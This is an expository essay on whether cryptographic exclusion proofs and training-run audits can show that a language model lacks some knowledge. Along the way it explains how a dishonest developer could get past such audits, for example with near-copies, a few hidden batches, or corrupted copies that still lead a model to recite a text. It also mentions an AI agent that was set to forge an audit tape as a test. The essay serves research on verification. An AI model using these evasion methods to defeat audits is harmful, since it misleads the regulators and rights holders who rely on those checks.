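# Whether proofs about training data can constrain what a model knows

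## What a proof about training data states

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. During training, the developer feeds the program a large collection of text in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Nearly everything the model knows about the world comes from this process, so knowing which texts the developer left out might tell an outsider something about what the model lacks. An exclusion proof is evidence, usually cryptographic, that lets an outsider check that given content is absent from a dataset. Researchers can build such proofs today, at least as prototypes, but how much they establish about a model's knowledge is a separate question.

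The corpus is the collection of documents, such as web pages, articles, books and code, on which a model is trained. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Training usually begins with pretraining, a long stage on a broad mixture of text. Shorter stages follow on data the developer has picked more carefully, including fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task or a manner of answering. In a small-scale example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens richer in instructive and specialist material, a stage called annealing. A document missing from the web text can still appear in the annealing data, so a claim about what a model was never trained on has to cover every stage.

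O'Brien and colleagues ran these stages to study filtering, which means removing documents (or parts of documents) on a subject before training, using word lists or classifiers. Their subject was biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. More than nine in ten had too few matches to be flagged and were kept. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small model the team had trained on 198,184 examples to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. The stricter version of the experiment skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The looser version filtered the pretraining data in the same way but kept flagged annealing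 documents that the classifier labeled as ordinary biology, so it removed only 4.96 percent of the annealing documents. The stricter filter removed nearly twice as much annealing data from the same corpus, so the amount removed depends on where someone decides the subject ends.

All this happens on the developer's own computers. A regulator, customer or author who hears that the developer filtered the data has only the developer's word for it, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer can falsify its reports about itself. The literature therefore distinguishes the developer (the "prover" or "trainer" in some papers), who makes a claim about the data and may be lying, from the verifier, who wants to check the claim with much less computation than retraining the model would take.

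### Checking that a document is absent

The developer first fixes the dataset with a commitment, so that it cannot change the data later without being detected. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as a way of locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. After publishing the fingerprint, the developer can open the commitment at chosen places and prove that the data revealed there matches the fingerprint. A dataset fixed in this way is a committed dataset.

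The usual fingerprint for a corpus is the root of a Merkle tree. The developer runs each document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The developer then hashes these strings in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one hash, the root, remains. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that changing a single document changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. To show that a document is in the dataset, the developer provides the hashes that sit beside the path from that document to the root. In a dataset of *n* documents, this takes log₂ *n* hashes, so a proof for one document in a billion needs thirty, which is less than a kilobyte.

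A document that is not in the tree has no path, so to prove its absence the developer sorts the documents before building the tree and shows the gap where it would be. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) outlines this proof, which consists of the paths for the records immediately below and above the missing record's place.

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) uses the same method. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) gives the example of a small domain that contains the names "a" and "d" and nothing between them. The domain's owner signs a record that the next name after "a" is "d". Anyone who asks for "b" receives that record and can infer that "b" does not exist. The owner could not sign a separate denial for every nonexistent name, because there is no end of them, and a forger could replay a single general denial against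 names that do exist. Signing the gaps avoids both problems, but it also reveals the neighbouring names, so anyone could go from gap to gap and list the whole domain. A later version of the system therefore hashes the names and sorts them by hash, which would also suit a developer with a private corpus.

People who look up an address trust the domain's owner and worry about forgers in between, but with training data, the party that builds the tree is the one under suspicion. A dishonest developer could file a forbidden document out of order, so that a search in the correct position would miss it. The developer must therefore also prove that the whole list is in order, or let an auditor see enough of it to check.

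The other limitation is that the hash identifies an exact text. Removing one comma from a document changes its hash entirely, so the developer could train on the altered copy and truthfully prove that the original is absent.

### Tying the weights to the dataset

Proving that a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted material doesn't help if the developer trained the model on a different dataset. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) makes this point and lists verifying that a developer did *not* train a model on a given dataset as an unsolved problem. The verifier needs what Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call computational integrity in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, which is assurance that a stated output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Here, the program is the training procedure, the input is the committed dataset, and the output is the weights.

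Zero-knowledge proofs would give the strongest assurance. They let a developer convince the verifier that a computation took place as described while keeping its private parts hidden. But they are slow to produce. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training would take more than eighty years on the same machines. Even that estimate is too low for full training, because the fine-tuning they measured changes only a small add-on and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

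Developers can still prove a fair amount about small training runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds a Merkle tree whose entries each hold a training example, its source, its licence and a digest of how the developer prepared it. A public random seed fixes which examples go into each batch, and the developer shows a Merkle path to the root for each example, so the verifier can confirm that the declared batches come from the committed set.

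Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, judge that proving every training step of a whole language model is impractical with current techniques, so they prove a statement about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed weights reach on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations that their prototype covers takes 131 seconds. The proof concerns the model's behaviour and doesn't involve the training data, so an auditor can't use it to learn where the weights came from.

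The practical alternative is to keep records of the run and spot-check them. Choi and colleagues named this problem Proof-of-Training-Data and defined it. The developer presents weights, a dataset and a record of the run. The verifier must accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁. It must also reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any forged record that names a different dataset and can be produced with a feasible amount of computation. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues did not claim to have met this definition, but they offered a three-part set of heuristic tests.

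- The developer derives the random seed of the run from the hashes of all the documents. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so altering one bit of one document scrambles the order of everything. A developer who has trained on forbidden data cannot then search for an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.
- The developer saves the weights at intervals, and the verifier checks each saved copy for a telltale effect: a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. Sampling 1 percent of the data for this costs about 1.3 percent of the original training run.
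- The verifier retrains a few suspicious stretches of the run and compares the results with the saved copies.

Choi and colleagues tested their kit on a model with 124 million weights, and it caught a range of known forgeries. It is weaker at detecting secretly added data. The verifier cannot look for traces of texts it doesn't know about, so it can detect them only by retraining the right stretch of the run. When 5 percent extra data of a different kind was added to a single stretch, retraining that stretch revealed it clearly. But Choi and colleagues conceded that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method therefore could not yet detect copyright violations. This is about the worst gap for a claim that certain texts were excluded from training, because one book or a few hundred papers is a modest amount of data. The protocol also requires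 the developer to show the verifier everything. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own graded attempts, because nobody can commit in advance to data that do not exist yet.

Three years later, Liu and Sharma (2026) returned to the problem of secretly added data in *Training Witnesses*, which describes a system that runs alongside training and writes a signed log, called a tape. At each weight update, the software records a hash of the data batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state (the running figures carried from step to step) before and after the update. It then draws a random number that depends on what it has just recorded. In 1 percent of cases, the number triggers a replay, in which the software reruns the step from the declared data and compares the result with the record. Because the draw comes after the record, the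 developer cannot cheat only on the steps that will escape a check. To limit overhead, the fingerprint of the weights is a projection onto a small number of fixed directions. Liu and Sharma prove that any tampering the projection misses must change many weights at once, which makes it easier for a random check to catch.

The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the top of that range, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

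A verifier can also use the tape to check whether particular texts were in the training data. The software hashes every stretch of *L* consecutive tokens in every batch, so someone holding a text can hash its stretches the same way and look for matches. Removing a comma changes only the hashes of the stretches around it, whereas it would change the hash of a whole document. A paraphrase still escapes detection. Liu and Sharma offer inclusion queries (did the developer train on this sample?) and exclusion queries (did the developer leave this sample out?). They claim protection for both only in what they call open training, where the verifier has the data as well as the weights. When the verifier has only the weights, they claim protection against undeclared additions, such as test questions slipped into the training set. The developers whose exclusion claims most need checking mostly keep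 their data closed.

The guarantee is probabilistic. If *k* updates in the run are false, the run passes with probability at most ε raised to the power *k*, and with 1 percent of steps replayed, ε is 0.99 at best. At that value, the bound is 99 percent for one false update, about 37 percent for a hundred, and below 1 percent for five hundred. Liu and Sharma aim to detect quantities of data large enough to corrupt a model, and at those quantities their method catches cheating almost every time. But a document that the developer slipped into a single batch would very probably go unnoticed. Whether that matters depends on how much a model learns from one exposure.

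The system also asks the verifier to take several things on trust. Some of this is ordinary, such as the strength of the hashes and signatures. The rest is more particular:

- The program that writes the tape runs on the developer's own machine, and the verifier must assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or alter it. In the fast version only obfuscated code and some admittedly best-effort safeguards stand in the way. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full security audit. They set an AI coding agent to forging a tape, and after eight hours it had not managed to.
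- The training procedure itself must be small, or the developer could hide data in the code. The software measures the compiled program for this reason.
- The verifier must have the starting weights, and must assume that the developer has not smuggled knowledge in through them. For a run that starts from random numbers this is a mild assumption. For fine-tuning it is a large one, because the starting weights already hold whatever an earlier run put there, and the tape covers none of it.

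### From absence to ignorance

With these tools in view it is possible to write down the argument that would carry someone from a proof about data to a conclusion about knowledge. Call the documents that the developer claims to have left out the excluded set, and the knowledge that leaving them out is supposed to keep from the model the target subject. Then:

1. No document of the excluded set is in the committed dataset.
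2. The developer produced the weights from that dataset and nothing else.
3. All that the weights could hold about the target subject comes from the excluded set.
4. Nothing about the subject reaches the model in use.

Therefore the model does not know the target subject.

Safety regulators want this conclusion because a model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot teach anyone to make one, even after its other safeguards have failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Rights holders want the same conclusion because a model that contains nothing from a book cannot reproduce the book. Developers must publish summaries of their training content partly to help rights holders enforce their rights, according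 to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

If the premises are true, the conclusion looks hard to resist, at least on a plain understanding of "know". The argument therefore depends on whether its premises are true, and they are of very different kinds.

A proof can settle Premise 1. Given a committed dataset in verified order, two short paths through a Merkle tree show that a particular text is not in it, and the developer can repeat this for every text on the list. The verifier has to trust little beyond the hash function. The result covers only the texts on the list, so it depends on how complete that list is.

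Much of premise 2 can also be established, under certain conditions. Spot checks like Liu and Sharma's make it very unlikely that a developer trained on a large amount of undeclared data, provided that the sealed program is sound and the starting weights are clean. They are much less effective at ruling out a small amount. "Nothing else" also has to hold for every stage of training, including the stages that nobody recorded.

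Premise 3 concerns what a model could learn from the documents that stayed in the dataset. Suppose a developer excludes every research paper on growing a certain virus but keeps a textbook with a chapter on the same technique. The developer can correctly prove that each paper is absent. The hash tree doesn't show that the chapter teaches the technique, because a hash doesn't reveal what its text is about. The two filters in *Deep Ignorance* raise the same problem. The sets they discarded differed by thousands of documents or more, and a developer could prove the exclusion of either set equally rigorously, but neither proof would help anyone decide which set was the right one to remove. Defending premise 3 requires knowing what texts teach and what a model can work out from them, which cryptography does not address.

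Premise 4 can be false for reasons unrelated to the training data, because models in use receive text from users and often from search tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. If a user pastes a manual into the conversation, premise 4 is false, but every proof remains valid because the dataset, the tape and the weights are unchanged.

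## Senses in which a model can know something

The argument from data to ignorance ends with "the model does not know the target subject", and so far "know" has carried its everyday meaning. But people use the word for several different abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. Five matter here, and each has its own test:

1. Reciting. The tester gives the model the opening of a text and checks whether it continues the text word for word.
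2. Counterfactual memorization. The tester trains some models with a particular document and others without it, and measures how much the document's presence improves their predictions of its text.
3. Answering. The tester asks a factual question in a closed-book test, in which the model has only its weights to draw on.
4. Deriving. The tester asks for a fact that no training document contains but that other learned facts imply, and lets the model reason its way there.
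5. Doing. The tester sets a task that requires the knowledge and checks the result, whether or not the model ever states the fact.

An invented example can illustrate all five senses. Suppose that the city of Port Ellery had 84,000 inhabitants in 1931, and that one almanac in the corpus states this figure. Two statistical tables elsewhere in the corpus cover the same year, one listing 21,000 households in the city and the other an average of four people per household. The developer removes the almanac, keeps the tables, trains a model, and publishes a valid proof that the almanac is absent.

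### Reciting a text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used a strict version of the recitation test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They prompted a model with the first 25 tokens of a 50-token passage and counted a success only if the model's most likely continuation matched the other 25 exactly. They call this completion. Extraction is a stronger claim, because it also requires showing that the passage was in the training data.

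A model can complete a passage even when its training data contains no exact copy of it. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the document openings that each model could complete. They then deleted those passages from the corpus (151,598 of them for the model with 1.6 billion weights) and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new models completed about 1 percent.

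Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a handful of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, which explains how they survived. Under the strictest filter, more of what survived was text that any decent model could predict, such as a count in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on another model and reports that the memorized passages include many software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in many slightly different copies. The 40 percent therefore applies to passages that were unusually likely to have near-copies, and a random page of the corpus would probably survive much less often.

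A dishonest developer could cause the same effect on purpose. Liu and colleagues took short texts too recent for their models to have seen, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After a little fine-tuning on those copies, even a model with half a billion weights recited the original. Liu and Sharma's search for matching stretches of tokens would find nothing in such copies if it looked for stretches longer than the surviving fragments.

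In the Port Ellery case, recitation should fail because a model cannot guess 84,000 from the form of the sentence, the way it can guess the next Roman numeral. If the model completes the almanac's sentence correctly, some other page probably quotes the almanac.

### The difference one document makes

Recitation tests pick up a lot of text that appears all over the web. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to isolate what a model owes to one particular document, and defined the following quantity for a document *x*:

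mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*]

Here *S* is a random subset of the corpus, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. The first term is the average score of models that trained on *x*, and the second is the average score of models that did not. Comparing a single pair of models would not work, because random variation between training runs would hide the effect of one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300.

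A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised a model's accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which differ only in the company and the prices, scored about 0.04, because a model that hadn't trained on one notice had trained on others just like it. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a measure that excludes common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France.

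So a low score is not evidence that a model lacks a fact. If the almanac was the only source for Port Ellery's population, the almanac's sentence would probably have a noticeable score, because only models trained on it would supply the right number. If fifty websites had copied the figure, the score would drop towards zero, even though the model would supply the figure more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document helps a model predict a different one. When models trained on one report of a turkey recall, the gain was 0.21 for that report and 0.04 for a report of the same recall on another website. Their models had only about 112 million weights, and they suspected that more capable models would show stronger effects between documents that share a meaning but few words.

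### Answering from the weights

The everyday way to test knowledge is to ask questions. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this test to find out what information a model contains. The largest model in the paper, GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest of the four models. All four were trained on the same text, so even a complete description of the data would not have told an auditor how many questions each could answer.

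A model can also reproduce its training text exactly and still fail to answer questions about it, according to *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an experiment with biographies of individuals. Once the training data included questions and answers about some of the people, the model could answer questions about the others.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found a similar gap with invented events. They had a language model write fact sheets about the events, and then news articles, blog posts and other documents based on the sheets. For testing, they kept only questions that the same language model could not answer without the documents. Then they fine-tuned existing models on either the sheets or the documents, mixed with ordinary web text. The models trained on the fact sheets memorized most of them, yet improved less on the questions than the models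 trained on the more varied documents. A proof that one reference work is absent from the training data may therefore matter less than it seems if the same facts remain scattered through articles.

An auditor of the Port Ellery model would use a fill-in-the-blank question, not a multiple-choice one, to ask how many people lived there in 1931. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores rose even for events they had held out of training, so a correct choice does not show that the model learned the particular fact.

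### Deriving what the data imply

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into axioms, which are given facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In its example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly, by training a new model on data without it. The new model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", which the developer cannot also remove without damaging the model's ability to reason about zebras. If a user explains in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The paper calls this ununlearning and concludes that even perfect removal does not fully control what a model can be used for, and that developers will also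 have to filter prompts and outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues argue the point without an experiment, and their argument depends on who supplies the missing step. In their zoo example, the user already knows what a tiger is and gives the model only a label. A user who doesn't know a theorem can't supply that step and has to rely on the model to find which of its many axioms to combine. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to foresee what a set of harmless facts will imply. Removing a theorem may therefore still slow down a user who could not have stated it, especially when the derivation is long.

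For Port Ellery, the axioms are the number of households and the average household size, and the theorem is their product, the population. Removing the almanac leaves both axioms in the training data. Removing the tables too would also remove whatever the model knows about housing in every other city they cover.

A model may not carry out such a derivation. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights on facts about fictional people. It learned, for example, one person's birth year and that a second person was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, it was right 5 percent of the time, which is chance, since there were twenty possible years. When the prompt contained both facts, it was right every time. The model had learned the facts and could do the reasoning,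 but it did not combine the facts when they were missing from the prompt.

That model is far weaker than current ones, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can derive. It does show how to set up the test. The auditor should first confirm that the model has learned each premise, then ask for the conclusion with no premises in the prompt and let the model write out its steps. A wrong answer without those steps shows only that the model cannot answer immediately.

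### Doing a task with the knowledge

A model can also use knowledge that it never puts into words. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, distinguishes between memorizing an algorithm as a description of its steps and memorizing it as a behaviour that the model carries out when given an input. In the Port Ellery case, a tester might ask how many polling stations the city needed in 1931 at one for every 3,000 inhabitants. An answer of 28 would show that the model knew the approximate population, even if it had failed when asked for the population directly.

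GPT-2's French is the best-known case of a skill that appeared where the training data seemed to rule it out. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English web pages from the training corpus. They then gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to translate more. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary that earlier researchers had built automatically. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems built for translation, though the best such system scored 33.5.

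Radford and colleagues were surprised and ran a language detector over the corpus. It found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Much of the French they show is a phrase or two inside an English page, often with the translation beside it, such as a quoted remark that the word "perfume" is somewhat better in French.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts the episode as a case of knowledge that seemed to be missing from the training data, and uses it to argue for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports that other common English corpora also contain hundreds of millions of non-English tokens, even when less than 1 percent of the text is non-English. How well a model handled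 a language depended strongly on how much of that language it had seen.

So GPT-2 had some French to learn from. But "English web pages, with the foreign ones removed" was a fair description of the documents, and it would not have led a reader to expect a model that translates French. OpenAI could have committed to that corpus and correctly proved that it contained none of the articles in a French newspaper. It is fair to object that GPT-2's French was poor and that the filter therefore mostly worked, but how poor it was depended on the task. Translating into English draws heavily on a model's English, which was strong in GPT-2, and a tester who had tried only translation into French would have found much less ability.

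### What an exclusion proof settles

An exclusion proof bears directly on reciting and on counterfactual memorization, because both concern a particular text. If the almanac was not in the committed dataset, and the weights came from that dataset alone, then nothing in the model's behaviour is due to the almanac's presence, and this can be established without training 400 models. The proof rules out extraction of the almanac by definition but does not rule out completion, so it is good evidence against recitation only if the developer also looked for near-copies. The proof is still valuable to a rights holder, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues regard verbatim memorization, not the learning of facts, as the main copyright risk.

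Answering, deriving and doing concern facts and skills, which can come from anywhere in the corpus. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates observed information, the data a model meets in training, from latent information, the patterns it learns across many examples. A developer can find observed information, delete it before training and then prove that it is gone. Latent information can't be deleted this way because it is spread across many examples. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may still generate a certain phone number after a developer deletes every page containing it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

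For Port Ellery, the proof shows that the model did not get the figure of 84,000 from the almanac. Whether the model can produce the figure anyway depends on the two tables, any other page that mentions the city, and whether the model combines the two numbers.

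## Excluding documents and excluding information

The developer in the Port Ellery example proved that the almanac was absent but kept two tables whose figures multiply to the population the almanac listed. The proof established document exclusion, the absence of particular documents from the training data. A regulator worried about a hazardous subject wants information exclusion, the absence of anything from which a model could learn the subject or work it out. Developers can also make claims between these two, and the stronger the claim, the less of it a proof can establish.

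### From one document to everything that bears on a fact

The weakest claim is that an exact document is absent from the training data, which a sorted Merkle tree can prove. Someone has to decide which texts go on the list of excluded texts, but nobody has to judge what they mean. A publisher can supply its catalogue, and a regulator can supply a set of research papers.

Models can recite passages that researchers deleted from the training data if near-copies remain, so a developer may want to claim that neither the document nor any reworded copy is present. A hash can't define "reworded copy", but a program can approximate it, for example by flagging documents that share long stretches of text with the original or by using a classifier to compare meanings. The developer could then prove that this program flagged nothing in the whole committed dataset. Such a proof is well defined, though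 for a large corpus it would take a great deal of computation with current techniques. Its value would depend on the program, because whoever writes the similarity rule and sets its threshold decides what counts as a copy, and a Finnish translation of the document would pass unless the rule covered translations.

A developer could also claim that no text in the corpus states a particular fact, for example that Port Ellery had 84,000 inhabitants in 1931. It can be hard to say whether a text states such a fact. A sentence that gives the population as eighty-four thousand plainly does, but careful readers could disagree about one that gives it as twice the population of a neighbouring town, when the next paragraph gives the neighbour's population as 42,000. A proof can only cover the outputs of a particular classifier, so whoever labelled its training examples decides what counts as stating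 the fact.

The strongest claim is that nothing in the corpus bears on the fact. A classifier that reads one document at a time cannot check this, because whether a document bears on a fact depends on the other documents. The table of households bears on the population only because another table gives the size of a household. Staddon, Golle and Zimny, in *Web-Based Inference Detection*, tried to automate part of this judgement for people who want to release private data. Their tools extract the main keywords from the data, search a large collection such as the public web for documents that match some of them, and look in the results for keywords that the private data lacked. A new keyword suggests something that a reader could infer. A person then judges the dangerous-looking cases, but sees only the inferences that the search found.

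### The inference problem in databases

Database researchers met this difficulty, which they call the inference problem, decades before large language models existed. Chen explains in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* that access controls stop a user from opening a protected record, but not from working out its contents using records that anyone may read. Farkas and Jajodia (2002) survey the work on it in *The Inference Problem*.

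In the simplest case, excluded information can be recovered by subtraction. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of an electrical engineering department with one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract to find her salary. The paper also includes a table of counts in which one cell represents a single person. Blanking only that cell doesn't hide the count, because its column adds up to 38 and the other cells are 7, 27 and 3. The owner also has to blank a harmless cell in the column. If the row totals are public too, hiding one sensitive number requires blanking at least three harmless ones.

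Proving that the protection works is harder still. The owner must show that a different set of records would have produced the same published tables, so that a reader could not tell which set was real. Denning and Schlorer point out that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and they consider the check impractical for most applications.

Subtraction uses only information in the database, but other inferences also draw on outside knowledge. *Inference Attacks and Control on Database Structures* (Turkanović, Welzer Družovec and Hölbl, 2015) retells the case of a woman who pays privately for a genetic test for breast cancer risk and asks her doctor not to inform her insurer. The result is bad, so the doctor schedules a mammogram every six months. The bills go to the insurer, which guesses the reason and cancels her policy. To make that guess, the insurer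 needed only the bills, which it was entitled to see, and ordinary medical knowledge, which no database administrator could have deleted.

Turkanović and colleagues also describe six rules that Yip and Levitt drew up for detecting combinations of queries that expose a protected value. The rules are sound, meaning that whatever they detect is a genuine inference, but not complete, because attackers can find combinations that no rule covers. Thuraisingham (2002), in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, reports that researchers have proved the general inference problem unsolvable, which means that no single procedure, and so no list of rules, can settle it for every database. Web corpora are a harder case, because they lack the known columns that a database has.

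### Dalenius's aim and Dwork's theorem

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure broad enough to cover all these cases. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints it almost word for word. Under this definition, a release of statistics discloses something about a person if it lets someone determine a characteristic of that person more accurately than they could without it. This can happen even if the person did not take part in the survey and the survey did not ask about the characteristic. An agency that avoided all such disclosure would publish data from which nobody could learn anything about any individual. Information exclusion is the same aim applied to a subject instead of a person, and to a training corpus instead of statistics.

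In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) proved that no useful database can achieve Dalenius's aim in general. In her example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but anyone who also has the database can work out her height. Removing her record would not prevent this, because she need not be in the database.

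The proof turns this remark into a general recipe:

1. A useful database gives its users answers that they could not have predicted. Call the string of those answers *w*.
2. Suppose that a helper who knows the database picks a secret *y* from it. The helper then distils from *w* a string *r* of the same length as *y* that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *w*. A standard tool called a randomness extractor does this with the help of a public random seed, provided that *w* is unpredictable enough.
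3. The helper publishes the seed and a scrambled copy of *y*, in which every bit is flipped wherever *r* has a 1. Since *r* looks random, so does the scrambled copy, and it is nearly worthless to someone without the database.
4. A user of the database learns *w*, recomputes *r* from *w* and the seed, flips the bits back and reads *y*.

The user's chance of learning a secret exceeds an outsider's by at least 1 − (γ + μ + ε), where γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, μ is the chance of finding one without the helper's hint, and ε measures how far *r* falls short of true randomness. All three can be small, so the gap can be close to 1. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack, because Dwork's full proof uses a version of the extractor that recovers the same *r* from a slightly wrong copy of *w*.

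Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, later cautioned against reading too much into this. The theorem shows that one harmful hint exists, and the hint is arguably contrived. They attribute the result to the requirement that the database be useful, writing that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". For a training corpus, the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever else a reader may know, but it doesn't show that any particular corpus reveals anything. In response, Dwork replaced Dalenius's aim with a weaker one, differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the results.

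### Counting a fact in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, makes it possible to say how much a deletion removes. If a fact has *n* equally likely values, the uncertainty about it is log₂ *n* bits. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces the uncertainty about the other, on average. For a fact *Y* and a document *X*, it is

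I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty before reading the document and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose Port Ellery's harbour has eight berths. Each is on the north or south quay, roofed or open, and deep or shallow, with every combination occurring once. The night ferry docks at one of them. A reader who knows only the layout considers all eight equally likely, so learning the ferry's berth provides 3 bits of information. The timetable names the berth. Three other documents mention the ferry in passing: a letter complaining about the walk to the ferry on the north quay, a photograph whose caption mentions the roof over the ferry, and a dredging notice that lists the ferry among the vessels needing deep water. Each of these halves the number of possible berths, so each reveals one bit.

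| Documents the developer removes | Berths still possible | Bits the corpus still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Timetable | 1 | 3 |
| Timetable and letter | 2 | 2 |
| Timetable, letter and photograph | 4 | 1 |
| All four | 8 | 0 |

The timetable gives 3 bits about the fact to someone who has read nothing else and 0 bits to someone who has read the other three documents, so how much information it adds depends on what else is in the corpus. A rule that removed any document giving more than one bit on its own would delete the timetable and keep the other three, from which the fact can still be fully recovered.

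A document can provide no information about a fact by itself and still help reveal it. If we replace the letter with a notice that the ferry and the mail boat now share a quay and another that the mail boat docks on the north side, neither notice alone makes any berth more likely for the ferry. Together they provide one bit of information about where it docks. Similarly, the remark about Terry Gross's height was harmless until someone had the average.

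The calculation is this easy only because the example comes with a list of possible values and their odds. Nobody could write down that list for a subject such as growing a virus.

### Zero information about a sample

Even a calculation that gives exactly zero mutual information can be misleading. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering as an experiment with two datasets, one safe and one harmful, drawn independently of each other. A filter removes some fraction of the harmful dataset, and a training procedure turns the remaining data into weights. If the filter removes the whole harmful dataset, the weights depend only on the safe data and on choices unrelated to the harmful data. The mutual information between the harmful dataset and the weights is therefore exactly zero.

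Rosati and colleagues stress that this quantity doesn't measure everything the model knows about the harmful task, though it sounds like information exclusion. Suppose a developer draws a thousand addition problems at random, keeps them all out of training, and trains a model on schoolbooks written without knowledge of the draw. Someone who inspected the weights could not guess better than chance which problems the developer had drawn, so the mutual information is zero, but the model may still solve all of them.

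Mutual information measures only what varies from one draw to the next. The rules of addition are the same for every draw, so knowing them contributes no bits. Neither does knowing the biology behind any set of questions about viruses. Rosati and colleagues' result holds even if training starts from the fixed weights of an existing model, which could already have learned the whole subject and still have zero mutual information with a fresh sample.

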